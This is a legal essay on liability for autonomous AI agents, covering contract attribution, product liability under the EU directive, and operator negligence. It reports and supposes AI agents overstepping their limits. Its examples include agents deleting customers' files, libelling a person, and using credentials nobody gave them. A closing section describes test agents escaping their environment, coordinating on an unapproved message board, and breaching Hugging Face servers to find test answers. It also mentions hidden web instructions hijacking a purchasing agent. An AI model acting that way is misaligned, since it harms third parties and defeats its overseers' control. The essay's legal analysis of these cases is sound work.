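The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that almost every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human, such as one who clicks a button knowing that this will complete a purchase. The Law Commission's holiday booking, in which the traveller's agent settles a price with the hotel's agent, therefore raises no difficulty in principle in those states.

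Section 14 leaves the contract's terms and other conditions to ordinary law. If the agent promised the subscriber a refund in return for renewing, and she renewed, she has a good claim under the contract. If it promised the refund for nothing in return, American and English courts would normally refuse to enforce the promise as a contract, and she would need to show, as Moffatt did, that she relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

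The same statute protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 books instead of 10, if the system gave no chance to correct it and the person promptly reports the error and returns the goods. It has no similar protection for an operator whose agent makes a bad bargain. The drafters' official comment treats software as a tool and its user as responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

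The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, it attributes an action carried out by an automated system to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The user's failure to foresee an action does not change this. The model law takes effect only where a legislature enacts it.

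It then makes an exception. The other party may not rely on an action if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the operator did not expect it. The operator's surprise is therefore not enough on its own. An ordinary refund would bind the subscription company, since the customer had no reason to think anything had gone wrong. An offer of a lifetime's free service and a car would probably not. Someone who hid instructions in a web page to trick a purchasing agent into paying ten times the price could not hold its operator to the deal, provided the operator could not reasonably have expected the trick. As such tricks become well known, operators will find it harder to argue that they could not have expected them.

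### Whose knowledge counts?

The argument about mistake in *Quoine* depended on what B2C2 knew. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake about a term makes a contract void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set the contract aside if the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. Because software has no knowledge, the judges had to decide which person's knowledge to treat as B2C2's.

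The court looked to the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen. It asked whether he had set the price of 10 bitcoin when he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to profit from this. It considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, because someone who learns of a fault and lets the program run on should not be better off than someone who planned it. Boonen had set the price mainly so that the software would keep working when orders ran out, and had twice lowered it. He knew nothing of Quoine's password error until the trades were over. The court said he would have had to foresee a highly unlikely combination of events to have the necessary knowledge.

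The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which is not a mistake about a term of the contract. Lord Mance, the fifth judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances of the trades, and such a trader would have recognised the mistake from a price 250 times the market rate. His approach suits AI agents better, because it does not depend on finding a human who had the price in mind.

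The majority in *Quoine* tied its reasoning to "deterministic" programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Tracing a strange price back to the programmer's state of mind makes sense if the programmer wrote the rule that produced it. This doesn't work for an AI agent that writes its own emails, because its developer trained a general model, its operator typed a sentence about lapsed subscribers, and neither had in mind the particular promise the agent made. *Quoine* leaves this case open. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore law, considers whose mental state should then count.

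The operator seems the better choice because the majority counted what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract, as well as what the programmer knew. The majority also repeated the rule that a court may treat wilful blindness, or shutting one's eyes to the obvious, as actual knowledge. An operator who doesn't read an agent's outputs because it has always behaved well is not wilfully blind, but one who stops reading after the first embarrassing email may be.

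### The software vendor as the employer's "agent"

Derek Mobley applied for at least 80 to 100 jobs with employers that he believed used Workday's software to screen applicants, and every one rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, employers may not use practices that disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

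Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because the federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Workday's customers had allegedly given it the traditional hiring task of rejecting applicants. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her warning that an artificial line between software and human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She rejected Mobley's other argument, that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find jobs for anyone.

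The agent in this reasoning is Workday, a company that can be sued, and not its software. The judge could therefore use the word without conflicting with the rule that an agent must be a legal person. What the software did counted as Workday's own conduct, and nobody had to show that the software itself had broken the law. In June 2026 she held, on the claims under California's employment discrimination law, that Workday's liability for its own part in screening was direct and did not depend on its customers' liability, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. These were rulings on whether the claims could proceed, so the judge assumed the alleged facts were true.

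In May 2025, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to bring their age claims together, and more than 15,000 have joined. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she ruled in June 2026 that legal privilege protected Workday's bias tests of its own software from disclosure. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that they cannot.

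On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the wider class actions that the applicants want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments. Workday says it is a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", because recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject. It also contends there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants, and that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

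If the recruiters really made each decision, there may be little to attribute to Workday. But Workday, or any operator in its place, could not make that argument if its agent's rejections took effect without anyone reading them. The subscription company can't make it either, because its agent chose who received the special offer and left out older customers. That choice is naturally the company's own. Whether it was unlawful depends first on whether a discrimination statute covers customers as well as employees.

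### Where attribution stops

Most claimants who have benefited from attribution had dealt with the company. Moffatt read the chatbot's answer and bought a ticket, and B2C2 had a contract. The rival founder whom the agent libelled received no promise and relied on nothing, so neither contract nor negligent misrepresentation helps her, and she has to sue for defamation.

The partner company whose records the agent deleted may have a contract in which the operator promised to keep its data safe. Breach of contract often requires no carelessness, so it may be enough that the deletion counts as the operator's act. Without such a contract, treating the deletion as the operator's act only identifies the defendant, and the partner still has to show that the act was a legal wrong.

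Knowledge and intent are harder to attribute to the company. Mobley alleged that Workday knew its tools had harmful effects, but Judge Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because awareness of an effect is not intent to cause it. She allowed him to bring the claims again if the company's documents revealed a discriminatory purpose. He would need to show that a person had that purpose, because a rejection by software is evidence only of what the software did.

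The same limit applies to the Law Commission's example of false messages to investors. Attribution would justify the Commission's assumption that the company "made" the statements, but it would not establish the knowledge or recklessness that the offence requires. An employee may acquire that knowledge while the agent is running. Once an employee reads an investor's complaint that a figure is wrong, the company can no longer rely on not having read the agent's messages if it lets the agent keep repeating the figure.

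## When is an AI agent a defective product, and who pays?

Vicarious liability and attribution concern the company that ran the agent, while product liability concerns the company that made it. The maker of a defective product has to pay for certain injuries it causes, even if the maker took every precaution. These rules may help an operator who never reads the agent's outputs by giving the injured person another company to sue, or they may hurt the operator by treating it as the maker.

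Legislators wrote product liability rules with bodily injury and broken property in mind, so the subscription agent is a poor example. Suppose instead that a company stores its customers' photographs online. It gets an agent from a developer, gives it access to the servers and tells it to "cut our storage costs". Nobody reviews what the agent does. Albums that customers have not opened for years take up the most space, so the agent deletes several thousand of them, including some customers' only copies.

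### Software counts as a product

Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's 1985 product liability directive covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the point by including software in its definition of a product. It applies to products that enter the market or first come into use after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December.

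Recital 13 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) mentions AI systems. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of the directive, and courts use them to interpret its articles. It makes no difference whether the software is on a device, runs in the cloud or is rented as a service, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

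Information is not a product, however. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper's health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice had nothing to do with the paper as a physical object. The developer of an agent that emails somebody dangerous advice could argue the same. The recipient would reply that writing the email is what the software does, and that, according to recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution". The photo customers don't need to win this argument, because the agent deleted their files directly.

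The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a program for running agents is therefore not liable under the directive. A company that builds the volunteer's program into a product it sells is liable for defects in the whole product, including the volunteer's part.

### Who is on the list

The manufacturer is liable first, and the term includes anyone who puts their own name or trademark on a product that somebody else built. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its customers to bear such losses.

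The maker of a defective component is liable too. If a defective language model made the agent unsafe, the photo customers could claim their whole loss from either the agent's developer or the model's developer. The two developers would then divide the cost between themselves. A small software firm can protect itself with a contract in which the larger manufacturer agrees not to claim the money back from it.

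When the AI developer is outside the EU, as many are, the customers can also sue the company that imported the product or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, a company that handled its warehousing or dispatch. If they can't identify any liable company in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. This resembles the cascade in Belgian press law, except that a foreign manufacturer remains liable alongside its importer. None of these companies can use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

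The directive's list of liable parties does not include a company that merely runs an agent. The storage company's customers could use the directive against it only if it counted as a manufacturer, importer or distributor, but they could still sue it for breach of contract.

### How safe does an agent have to be?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is objective and depends on the expectations of the public at large, not those of the particular victim or the company that bought the product. It concerns safety, not quality, so writing dull emails does not make an agent defective.

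A court must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in Article 7 matter for agents, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its cybersecurity, the effect of other products it is likely to work with, and its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. Under recital 32 of the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for behaviour that causes harm, so a developer can hardly defend an agent by arguing that nobody could predict what it would do.

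Warnings offer limited protection. Under Recital 31, liability cannot be avoided by listing every conceivable side effect, so an on-screen notice that the agent may make mistakes would not make a dangerous agent safe. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, by contrast, similar warnings helped defeat the claim. Releasing a better product later does not prove that the earlier one was defective, so the photo customers could not win merely by showing that next year's version asks before it deletes.

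Courts can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This rule could be powerful against software, because every copy of a given version is identical. A developer would answer that its customers gave those copies different goals and tools.

### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when someone else holds all the records. Article 9 therefore allows a claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible to demand relevant evidence from the defendant, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. Recital 42 extends this to documents that the defendant has to create by compiling what it already holds, so handing over raw logs may not be enough. Courts can restrict access to trade secrets but must not ignore a claim because of them.

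The court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The safety rule can be a requirement that the product keep logs. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage typically follows from it.

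A further presumption seems especially suited to AI cases. If the technology's complexity still makes a defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the claimant need only show that it is likely. Under Recital 48, claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

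This would have done little to help Shambaugh find evidence, even if his kind of loss counted, because the duty to disclose falls on a defendant in court, and the person who deleted MJ Rathbun's server was an anonymous hobbyist.

### Why later learning is no excuse

Manufacturers have a defence if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This makes sense for a kettle, which the manufacturer cannot change after selling it. Article 11 removes the defence if the defect is due to software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that was within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. Recital 50 expressly applies this to machine-learning algorithms. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can change the agent at any time, so it remains responsible for defects that develop after release.

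A developer that lets people download its model has a better argument. It can publish a new version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and recital 51 excuses a manufacturer whose security update the owner never installed. Courts will have to decide whether publishing a new version counts as being able to "supply" updates.

The other important defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was within the manufacturer's control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. The developer of the photo agent could argue that no one could have foreseen that this agent would delete these albums. The customers would argue that the defect was the lack of any check before a permanent deletion, and that engineers have long known about that risk. I expect the customers' description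 of the defect to win, but the developer would have a better chance with a stranger kind of failure.

Manufacturers can't reduce what they owe by blaming a third party. If an outsider hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, and the agent was less secure than the public is entitled to expect, the developer owes the victim full compensation. That amount can be reduced only if the victim, or someone for whom the victim is responsible, was also at fault.

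Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on sale.

### What the directive does not pay for

Only human beings can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the victim did not use exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data that the victim did not use for work. A claimant who has suffered one of these kinds of damage can recover the financial losses that result from it. Compensation for suffering depends on national law.

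The photo customers are among the people the new rules help, because the old directive did not mention data. A customer who paid a specialist to recover the albums could claim the cost. One with a free backup would have no financial loss, and whether anyone could claim for the sentimental value of a lost wedding album would depend on the country. A professional photographer whose portfolio was deleted would get nothing under the directive, which excludes data used even partly for work.

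Under Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. That rules out liability for most of what the subscription agent did. The founder might have a claim if the false article caused her an illness that a doctor could certify, but the rule about information would be an obstacle.

### Which countries have acted

A directive binds governments, which must put it into national law. Until they do, an injured person normally can't rely on it directly against a company. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many countries will miss it.

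Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three countries had finished transposing the directive into national law. Hungary was first, in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in June and July 2026. Twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

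Germany has since joined the first group. Hausding (2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) gave 8 October as the date of the parliamentary vote, and Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*) reports that the Bundestag passed the law that month, the first full revision of German product liability since 1989. The Swedish government set out its bill in August (Regeringskansliet, 2026, *En ny produktansvarslag*). In Austria, public consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky (2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*) complains that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

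National laws are supposed to be nearly identical, since the directive forbids stricter or weaker rules except where it allows them. One permitted difference is that Finland does not let producers argue that science could not have discovered the defect, while Germany does, except for genetically engineered products. Reed Smith also reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals word the presumption in complex cases less strictly, which would help people who sue over AI but which the directive does not clearly permit. A separate EU proposal on AI and fault failed, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a split among lawmakers over reviving it.

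Products already on the market stay under the old rules. An agent that went on sale in November 2026 would move to the new rules only if someone substantially modified it, because the modified version counts as newly supplied under recital 40. Substantial modification also determines whether an operator can become a manufacturer.

### Can an operator become a manufacturer?

Some operators are manufacturers from the start, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use". If the storage company rents a language model and builds everything else itself, including the program that runs the model, the connections to the servers and the safeguards, it has arguably developed a new product with the model as a component. It doesn't have to sell the agent, because using it for the first time in the course of business counts as putting it into service. A hobbyist who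 builds an agent outside any commercial activity is not liable in this way.

The harder case is an operator that obtains a finished agent and adapts it. Under Article 8(2) of the European Union's directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules don't define which changes are substantial, the directive sets two conditions. The change must affect the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

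An operator can change an agent a great deal without touching its code. A system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before any task, can turn a general assistant into a debt collector. Permission to delete files creates a hazard that an assistant limited to chat doesn't pose. Recital 39 supports treating such changes as substantial, because it describes a change to the product's intended functions or to its risk profile that way. The EU's AI Act also supports this reading. Someone who changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using it to screen job applicants, becomes its "provider" under that Act, and recital 13 of the directive treats providers as manufacturers.

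One argument for the narrow reading is that developers sell general-purpose agents for customers to configure. Any competent risk assessment would foresee prompts and tools, so the first condition will usually fail. The article also requires both conditions, since it joins them with "and", and a recital cannot override an article. Finally, the modification must be outside the manufacturer's control, and a change that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" is within it. A developer that publishes instructions for connecting an agent to a company's servers, or sells further training as a service, has probably consented to those changes. If so, it would remain liable for the result. Operators should not rely on this too heavily, however, because under recital 18 merely making a connection technically possible is not consent.

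The narrow reading seems right for an ordinary system prompt and for tools that the developer supports. If writing a system prompt made someone a manufacturer, nearly every business customer of an AI company would be one. Further training is a harder question because it changes the model itself. An operator that downloads an open model, trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests and gives it control of machinery has a weak argument that it is only a user.

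Under this wording, an operator that ignores a ban in the developer's terms could also argue that its change was foreseen, and therefore not substantial, because the developer must have foreseen a use to ban it. A sensible court would ask which uses the developer assessed as acceptable, but the article does not include that test.

An operator that becomes a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. This is easy enough to apply to a car with a new gearbox, but a model that has had further training may not have separate parts.

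Liability is harder to assign when an agent modifies itself. OpenClaw, which ran the agent MJ Rathbun, prompted it to rewrite the file that described its personality. Under recital 40, a substantial change through an AI system's continuous learning counts as a new supply when it happens, but the recital doesn't identify the supplier. The developer is the most natural answer if it designed the agent to change itself and can still update it.

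### Great Britain: the same software with and without a body

In Great Britain, strict product liability comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in its Legal Statement that this regime typically applies to AI only where it is part of a tangible product. Most standalone software is outside it. The Law Commission's household robot, including its software, is therefore a product, but the same software running in a browser would not be, even if it caused the same damage.

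The photo customers would have no claim under the 1987 Act and would have to rely on their contracts or on negligence. They might do better in Northern Ireland, because it has to implement the new directive by the same deadline as EU member states, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains. A developer that sells one agent throughout the UK may soon face strict liability in Northern Ireland but not in the rest of the UK.

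This may change, because the Law Commission is reviewing product liability. Until then, most cases depend on fault. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. An English developer therefore has something like the autonomy defence that the EU directive removes, but must show that the whole kind of act was unforeseeable, not just the particular act.

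### The United States: is an app a product?

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether it covers software. A product is traditionally defined as tangible property distributed commercially, though sufficiently similar things can also count. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court refused to apply New Jersey's product liability statute to a tool that helped judges decide whom to release before trial. A mother sued after a man who was released killed her son. The court held that the tool was neither tangible nor commercially distributed, and that information and recommendations are not products.

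*Garcia v. Character Technologies* went the other way. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. She sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of her claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

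Judge Conway's distinction between an app's design and the ideas it expresses would suit agents. The photo customers would complain about a design feature, the agent's ability to delete files without asking anyone. A founder who complained only about what an agent wrote would not have a product claim under this distinction, though she could try to redescribe her complaint as one about the missing check on posts that name people.

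Even where American law treats software as a product, liability for its defects is often less than strict. Herbosch explains that makers are liable without fault for manufacturing defects, where a particular item was made with a flaw. For design defects, courts commonly weigh the product's risks against its usefulness and ask whether the maker could reasonably have made it safer, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. Bad outputs usually come from training, which courts would treat as design. Herbosch proposes treating poor training data like a manufacturing defect, which would make developers liable for it without fault. American developers also have a duty to warn, but Herbosch doubts that they can explain a complex system's risks well enough for users to act on the warning.

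### Dividing the blame by percentage

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a jury can split blame between a system's maker and its user. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

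McGee settled separately. The claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had failed to make sure they paid attention. Tesla blamed the driver. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, and under Florida's rules Tesla owed only its own share, about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

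Under the EU directive, McGee's fault would not have reduced Tesla's liability to the two people the car hit, because he was a third party. They could have claimed full compensation from Tesla, which could then have tried to recover a share from McGee under national law. EU claimants therefore don't bear the risk that the person mostly to blame can't pay, whereas victims in Florida do.

McGee looked away from the road even though he knew that Autopilot required him to watch it. An operator who switches off a confirmation step, or ignores an instruction to review the agent's work, is in a position much like McGee's. An operator who buys an agent that the developer advertises as able to run unattended has a better excuse for not watching than McGee had.

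### When nothing malfunctioned

The storage company wanted lower costs, and the agent lowered them by deleting old files, which it had permission to do. The server did exactly what the agent told it to, with no bug or hacker involved. A developer would say that a product that does what its user asks is not defective, just as a knife is not defective because it cuts. Another company might have wanted the old files deleted.

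*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper from the European think tank Interface, asks who should have taken more care when an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction: the user in writing it, or the developer in making the agent able to handle it. The directive doesn't mention vague goals, but its test for a defect favours the view that the developer should have. Courts must consider foreseeable use, among other circumstances, and people normally give agents short, loose instructions. Being able to do so is a large part of what customers pay for. The public is also entitled to expect that a cost-cutting program will not permanently destroy other people's property without permission.

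This does not make every harmful choice a defect. If the company had typed "delete all albums that customers have not opened for five years", the agent would only have been carrying out the company's decision. Goals can fall anywhere between those two instructions, and a court would have to decide how much of the harm followed from the goal itself. The more the operator left to the agent, the more a bad choice of means looks like a fault in the agent.

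Proof would be harder than in the case of the exploding bottle, which is plainly broken. An agent that deletes the albums has reached its goal, so its developer would deny any obvious malfunction, and the customers might have to rely on the presumption for complex cases. Unlike the exploding bottle, which differs from the thousands that didn't explode, the agent is identical to every other copy, so a court has to judge the design. It may have to accept that a well-designed agent will occasionally do something terrible, and no article specifies how often that can happen before the design counts as defective.

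### Developers, operators and the cheapest precaution

The photo case supports Herbosch's argument that developers should bear most of the liability because they can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. One developer could require its agent to ask before deleting anything permanently, which would make every customer safer. Interface reaches a similar result by focusing on the user's loss of control. It proposes five levels of autonomy, with liability moving from the user to the developer as the level rises, much as it does under UK law for self-driving cars. An operator whose agent chooses its own methods would be near the top of that scale.

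But an operator chooses how much autonomy to give an agent and which tools it has, whereas a passenger in a self-driving car can't redesign the car's controls. The storage company wrote the goal and also decided that a cost-cutting agent should be able to delete customers' files. It could easily have withheld that permission, and the developer may not have known that the servers held family photographs. If high autonomy always moved liability to the developer, operators could reduce their own exposure by supervising less.

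The UK taskforce's approach to general-purpose AI partly reflects this reply. According to SCL, the taskforce thinks developers of the underlying models will generally be less exposed to liability when the harm comes from a use that was unforeseeable or that someone further down the supply chain failed to test properly. Herbosch, too, thinks a doctor who knows a tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should share the responsibility. He also worries that heavy liability could delay useful products, because much of the benefit of improving an early AI system goes to people who never paid for it. This worry leads to the suggestion that society might bear some of the cost, but that would help someone who has lost their photographs only if there were a fund to pay them.

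Under the directive, the two arguments would matter less to the photo customers, because they could claim their full loss from the developer if the agent was defective, however careless the storage company had been. Any dispute over dividing the blame would be between the developer and the storage company, which can agree in advance how to share the loss. In Florida, that division of blame could determine how much the customers receive.

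## When is the operator itself at fault?

A customer's negligence claim against the storage company over the deleted photographs is about the company's own carelessness, so the customer does not have to show that the agent did anything wrong or was a defective product.

An operator that reads none of its agent's outputs can still be careless in choosing the agent's goal and permissions, deciding how closely anyone supervises it, or keeping it running.

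### Does the operator owe strangers a duty?

A company that looks after its customers' property owes them a duty of care. Strangers have a harder time claiming one, because English and American law seldom make one person responsible for stopping another from doing harm. The House of Lords, then the highest English court, allowed an exception in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Seven young offenders were on a training exercise on an island in Poole Harbour, and the claimant alleged that the three officers in charge had gone to bed. The boys tried to escape on one yacht and damaged another. The judges held that, if the facts were as alleged, the officers owed the second yacht's owner a duty of care, because damage to nearby boats was a very likely result of leaving the boys alone.

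An operator is in a weaker position than the officers in one respect, because the law held the officers responsible for boys who made their own choices, whereas an agent is the operator's own tool. But Lord Diplock limited the duty to people whose property was close by and likely to suffer in the escape. Physical distance doesn't limit which systems an agent can reach over the internet, so a court could instead ask which systems the agent's goal gave it a reason to approach. For example, an agent told to win back subscribers is quite likely to look for addresses in a partner's customer records.

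Negligence law also offers little compensation for purely financial losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a large gas leak in Los Angeles could not recover the income they had lost, because the leak had not injured their people or damaged their property. The same rule may prevent a company from recovering what it pays specialists to investigate an agent's break-in, unless a court treats altered or deleted data as damaged property.

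### How much care is enough?

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while the employee who should have been on board was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless not to take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the storage agent wrongly deletes a large number of albums, and that this would cost customers $500,000. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. If having an employee approve permanent deletions costs $3,000 a year, a company that skips this step is careless. If having someone read everything the agent does costs $90,000 a year, the company does not have to do it under the formula. Courts rarely have figures like these, but they make the same comparison. *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966)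 concerned oil from a ship that caught fire in Sydney Harbour. The Privy Council held that a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk if removing it would cost nothing.

Failing to read the outputs is therefore not negligent in itself. The operator must have skipped a precaution that was worth the burden. For most agents, the easiest precaution is to withhold permissions the agent doesn't need. The subscription agent could have done its job without access to the partner's database, and the settings would show who granted that access. Wording the goal carefully is also easy, since adding "without deleting customers' files" takes a few seconds. It is less reliable, though, because agents sometimes break their instructions, so an operator that relied on that sentence alone would have to explain why it expected the agent to follow it.

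Supervising an agent can cost more than the agent saves. An operator can reduce that cost by checking a sample of the agent's work, setting up alerts or holding back the few actions that nobody can undo. Once the operator learns of a problem, the case for intervening is much stronger, because further harm is much more likely and stopping an agent usually takes very little effort. MJ Rathbun's operator would therefore be easier to criticise for leaving the agent running for six days after its attack on Shambaugh than for originally telling it to blog.

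An operator may be at fault for not reading its agents' outputs even if nobody else in its industry reads theirs. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but the court decides whether the practice was good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt a useful device.

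### What logs and earlier incidents prove

Only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, so the result depends heavily on how broadly a court describes that kind. It is easy to foresee that an agent with database access may damage data, but it may not be easy to foresee that an agent will find an unknown security flaw in another company's system.

Earlier incidents help to settle whether the operator is at fault. If an agent has once used a password nobody gave it, its operator can hardly claim to be surprised when it does so again. The editor in *Capper v. Wayman* lost on similar reasoning, because he knew that his sub-editor had misused a rival's telegrams before. Incidents at other companies also count if a reasonable operator would have heard of them.

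Logs record what the agent did and when. Alerts and staff messages show who saw it and what they decided. An operator that keeps logs but never reads them gains little, because negligence also covers what it ought to have known, and a judge may well think that a company should read its own alerts. Keeping no logs is not much safer, since a claimant can argue that a careful operator would have kept them. Someone who destroys logs after a dispute has begun risks an instruction allowing the jury to assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable. MJ Rathbun's operator, who deleted the server, might face that problem if they were ever identified.

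### OpenAI's test and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was both their developer and their operator, and it has published much of the evidence itself. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had been taking ExploitGym, an internal test of 898 tasks that prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation, meaning the use of security flaws to get into software. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that stop customers from using its models for attacks, to measure the most the models could do.

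The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in a service connected to the test environment, then searched for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to go there. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with the evaluation group METR, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an unapproved message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

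In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had observed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, as early as late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the staff on call advised that the run could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in the service they were misusing, and responders found that its administrator controls had been compromised. The leaders handling the outage did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

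How OpenAI learned of the intrusion matters in the lawsuits, and the accounts differ. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's network, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. The accounts can be reconciled, because OpenAI's alert concerned its internal systems and the companies needed information from both sides to establish that they were investigating the same event. On either account, the agents had finished their attack on Hugging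 Face about six days before OpenAI noticed anything.

### Was OpenAI careless?

A court hearing a negligence claim would look for a careless decision before 10 July, when the agents began using Hugging Face users' credentials.

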